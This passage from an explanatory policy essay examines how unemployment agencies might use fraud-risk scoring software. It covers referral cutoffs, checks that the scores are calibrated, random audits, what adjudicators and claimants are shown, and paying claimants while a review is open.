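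*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimizes the cost of errors while capping the share of cases a system can refer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, went further by estimating which reviewer was most likely to be right on each case and assigning cases within each person's capacity. In tests on financial fraud alerts, their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

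The nine analysts in those tests were simulated, and most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Their method is practical in that it needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case. But it also needs the correct answer for each case, which unemployment agencies often don't have.

### Are the probabilities accurate?

The rule can fail badly if p is inaccurate. If software gives a group of claims a 99% chance of being improper but the true share is 80%, denying them appears to cost $50 a claim but actually costs $1,000, ten times as much as a referral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed more generally that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

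To check calibration, an agency can group past claims by score, investigate them and compare the results with the scores. About 90% of the claims with scores near 90% should be improper. A percentage in a chatbot's answer needs the same test.

Extreme scores take the most evidence to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the claims above the denial cutoff are proper, the agency would have to investigate 149 of them at random and find no proper ones. If it found one, it would need to investigate 236 in all and find no others. The payment cutoff takes fewer claims to check. If the agency investigated 29 random claims below it and found no improper ones, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the claims there are improper.

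Scores can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 claims have a score of 90% and 900 of them are improper, as expected. If 100 of the 1,000 come from people who started a job partway through a quarter, like the cook in the earlier example, only 40 of those 100 might be improper. The agency should therefore check the scores' accuracy separately for each kind of flag and claimant.

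### Why a good score goes bad

Calibration does not last, because thieves change their methods when a state blocks them, mass layoffs change the mix of honest claims, and agencies change their rules. For example, Michigan's recent switch to weekly certification probably made a late certification weaker evidence of a problem.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones, which differ from anything in the system's training data. Software should refer unfamiliar claims to a person even when it scores them as very likely or very unlikely to be fraud, because nothing in the data supports those scores. Methods such as those in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) can guarantee an error rate, but only if new cases resemble the old ones.

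A software update can also change how a system decides. Caputo proposes that agencies document each version of an AI system and go through a new legal process when an update effectively amends the rule the system applies. An agency could at least repeat its calibration check before it uses the new version on real claims.

The hardest problem is that an agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates, and sometimes not even then. If Michigan had trained a model on its 62,784 unappealed fraud findings, about 70% of the examples would have been findings the state later withdrew. The model would probably have learned that people who do not answer questionnaires commit fraud, and each new default finding would have seemed to confirm this.

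### Checking claims at random

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of all claims, including those the software did not flag. States already draw weekly random samples of paid and denied claims for a different purpose, and independent investigators recheck them. This program is currently authorized through August 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026).

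The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* reports that about 14.3% of the money paid in the year to June 2023 was an overpayment, and that fraud accounted for 5.3% of all payments. The investigators also found that many denials that year were wrong.

| Reason for the denial | Estimated number of denials | Share that were improper |
|---|---|---|
| Too little in past earnings | 1.43 million | 11.3% |
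| The way the job ended | 1.41 million | 11.1% |
| Continuing requirements, such as being available for work | 3.30 million | 12.9% |

Together these rates imply about 740,000 improper denials in a year, although one person can have several. Agencies or judges had already corrected about 120,000 of them. O'Rourke puts the improper share at between 9% and 19% over the past decade, so this year was not unusual. The figures for denials are less certain than those for payments, because investigators completed roughly half of the denied cases without interviewing the claimant.

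The audits also provide rare data on how strongly a claimant's failure to reply suggests a problem. Investigators found improper payments in 14% of cases where the claimant answered their questionnaire and 25% of cases where the claimant did not. The 25% may be too high, since failing to reply can itself affect eligibility. Not answering makes a problem more likely, but three-quarters of those who did not answer had no error. At p = 0.25, denying would cost $3,750 in the example, compared with $250 for paying and $100 for a perfect review.

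These samples are too small to test a particular flag. Most states must audit only 480 paid claims a year, and the ten smallest only 360. Random checks also find few of the fraudulent claims that a flag misses. The imaginary agency's flag missed 20 fraudulent claims among 9,330 unflagged ones, so a random check of 1,000 unflagged claims would find about two. An agency could sample claims with scores just below the cutoff more heavily and weight the results so that they represent all claims.

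Mixing random claims into the ordinary workload may also help the reviewers. According to *Too Much of the Same* (2026), systems that learn when to defer can send people a disproportionate share of the rarer kind of case. A reviewer who sees mostly fraud might come to expect fraud.

### When a question would help more than a reviewer

A probability near 50% can mean that the evidence is complete but evenly balanced, so someone has to weigh it, or that the file lacks a fact that would settle the case. Afane and colleagues draw this distinction by asking separately how sure a system should be of its answer and whether it has enough information to answer at all.

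The cook's file lacks her start date. An adjudicator with the same records as the software can only guess, though perhaps better than the software would. Suppose p is 0.5 and the adjudicator is right 80% of the time. A referral then has an expected cost of $700, compared with $500 for paying the claim, which is the cheapest choice without her answer. If her answer makes the adjudicator right 95% of the time, the expected cost of a referral falls to $250. Asking her therefore saves $250, minus the cost of asking and waiting.

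An AI aid should be able to prepare a question as well as pay, deny or refer a claim. The checklist method from the Colorado tests already does this. When the agency suspects identity theft, staff should ask the worker the question using contact details that did not come from the claim, such as an address in an employer's records.

### What the adjudicator should see

For the cook, a useful screen might look like this:

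| Information | What the adjudicator reads |
|---|---|
| Records in conflict | She reported no earnings in weeks 1 to 8. Her employer reported $4,500 for the whole quarter. |
| Innocent explanation | She started in week 9. Five weeks at $900 would come to exactly $4,500. |
| Not yet established | Her first day of work and her pay in each week |
| Next step | Ask her and the employer for those facts. |
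| Past record of this flag | Of the last 100 flags of this kind that staff investigated, 27 led to a confirmed overpayment. |

A flag showing only "94% fraud risk" would give the adjudicator nothing to check. The record of how often past flags were correct should come from full investigations of a random sample, because a count of the flags staff accepted could include wrong ones they accepted out of automation bias.

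Experiments suggest that showing people a model's uncertainty helps, within limits. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people used a model's advice to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence in each case relied on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their decisions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they knew little that the model did not.

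In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right.

Neither experiment involved adjudicators or benefits, and neither tested a list of missing facts. But the income study suggests that such a list could work better than a percentage because it tells the adjudicator how to get information that the software lacks.

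*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes another approach, in which software chooses what information a person sees and the person always makes the decision. This could still be risky for an adjudicator, because software that leaves out the claimant's reply, as MiDAS did with Nathan Gazza's fax, may effectively decide the case. The adjudicator should always be able to open the whole file.

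The agency should also record who did what. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability as a risk when a model and a person share a decision. Michigan's "batch" entries were useful in court because they helped show who did what.

### What the claimant should see

The claimant needs the same facts in plain language, early enough to correct them. The law already requires much of this. The message to the cook could say that her employer reported $4,500 for the quarter, that she reported no earnings for eight listed weeks, and that both reports may be correct. It would then ask when she started work and what she earned each week.

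It should also tell her:

- that nobody has made a decision
- whether her payments will continue in the meantime
- when and how to reply, including by phone
- what will happen if she does not

Agencies have little reason to send a claimant her fraud probability. She can correct a start date, but she has no way to argue with a score of 62%. Agencies do have good reason to keep some identity signals secret, because a thief could use the explanation to avoid the next check. Even then, they can tell an honest claimant which document would clear her without revealing which phone number or address triggered the flag.

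### Should software approve but never deny?

A simple policy would let software approve claims but require a person for every denial. The case for this policy is strong in the example, because letting software deny claims with p above 0.98 would save the agency at most $100 per claim, the cost of a review. If only 90% of those claims were actually improper, each denial would cost an average of $400 more than a review.

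The audits found that 11.3% of denials for low earnings were improper, more than five times the 2% that the rule would allow, even though these denials are based on arithmetic. The sums may be correct, but the wage records are often incomplete. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in these denials, according to O'Rourke. States with a backup test based on more recent earnings often failed to apply it, and only 39% of the people they denied for low earnings got a decision on it.

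Fraud findings are even less suited to automation. If a false finding cost as much as the warehouse worker's $13,920 bill, the cutoff would be 99.3%. Even a certain overpayment is weak evidence of fraud. In the federal audits for Michigan, 21.5% of the money paid was an overpayment and 2.6% was fraud, so fraud made up about 12 cents of each overpaid dollar. The margin of error is wide and states define fraud differently, but the gap is too large to ignore.

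An approve-only policy has problems of its own. Automatic approvals can be wrong, and a claimant may have to repay money she spent in good faith. Reviewers might also assume any case the software did not approve is suspicious. Most importantly, software that cannot deny a claim can still leave it unpaid, so the policy needs a deadline after which the agency must decide or pay.

### Would thieves exploit it?

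If a gang learns that software pays claims with fraud scores below 10%, it will try to file claims that score 5%. The true probability of fraud in those claims would then be much higher than their scores. Random checks of approved claims are the best defense because any claim might be investigated, and the checks can reveal the new pattern.

The cutoffs should also differ by type of flag. An identity thief may collect a whole claim, worth about $7,000 on average, and the state will rarely get it back. If a wrong payment costs $7,000 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, referral becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 5%, down from 29% in the main example. A mismatch over one quarter's wages for a known worker does not justify a cutoff that low.

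### Delay

Review delays harm honest claimants. Suppose a review takes three weeks and each week of waiting does $100 of harm to an honest claimant. With perfect reviewers, the lower cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.31. An agency with slow reviews should therefore refer fewer cases, even though a nervous agency will want to refer more.

Michigan's recent record suggests that a state can require people to make fraud findings and still pay on time. In 2025 the state made 89% of first payments within 21 days and resolved first appeals in 24 days on average, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*. But 21% of payments were improper, and the 89% leaves out anyone the state never paid.

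### Paying while the case is open

An agency can avoid much of the harm of delay by paying during the review and recovering the money if the claimant loses. Some states already do this. Under a rule published by the Washington State Legislature, the state pays conditionally when it questions the continuing eligibility of someone who has already received benefits. Once it has given notice, it pays from the first week in which it detects an issue until it makes a determination.

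California adopted a similar policy in July 2021 after a lawsuit. KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations* reported that in June, about 120,000 people with continuing claims had been waiting more than 21 days for the state to resolve a question about their eligibility. According to KQED's *Still Waiting for Unemployment?*, the policy covered people who had received at least one week of benefits and then waited at least two weeks. The state later said in California EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance Updates* that it had paid hundreds of thousands of people under the policy. Judging the policy would also require knowing how many of them turned out to be ineligible and how much they repaid.

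Whether to pay a claimant during a review depends heavily on the chance of getting the money back if the claim is invalid. Suppose a review takes three weeks at $464 a week, and withholding payment would do $300 of harm to an honest claimant. If the state recovers half of its wrong payments, which is about Michigan's rate, paying during the review has the lower expected loss when the probability that the claim is invalid is below 0.30. If the state recovers only 3%, as Michigan did from imposters, the cutoff falls to 0.18. The $300 is a guess, and doubling it would raise the cutoffs to 0.46 and 0.31.

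This supports treating doubts about identity differently from doubts about eligibility. A state could confirm a new claimant's identity before paying her, then pay her while it settles why her job ended. California's policy still made new claimants wait for a determination, according to ABC10.

Conditional payments can leave a claimant in debt if the agency later rules against her. Four weeks at the average benefit come to $1,856, which she may already have spent on rent. California can waive an overpayment if repaying it would cause hardship and the claimant was neither at fault nor fraudulent. But ABC10 reported that federal guidance let claimants opt out of conditional payments only if they stopped certifying for benefits. Someone who doubts that she will win might reasonably prefer to wait for the decision, and it is hard to see why she should have to give up her claim to do so.
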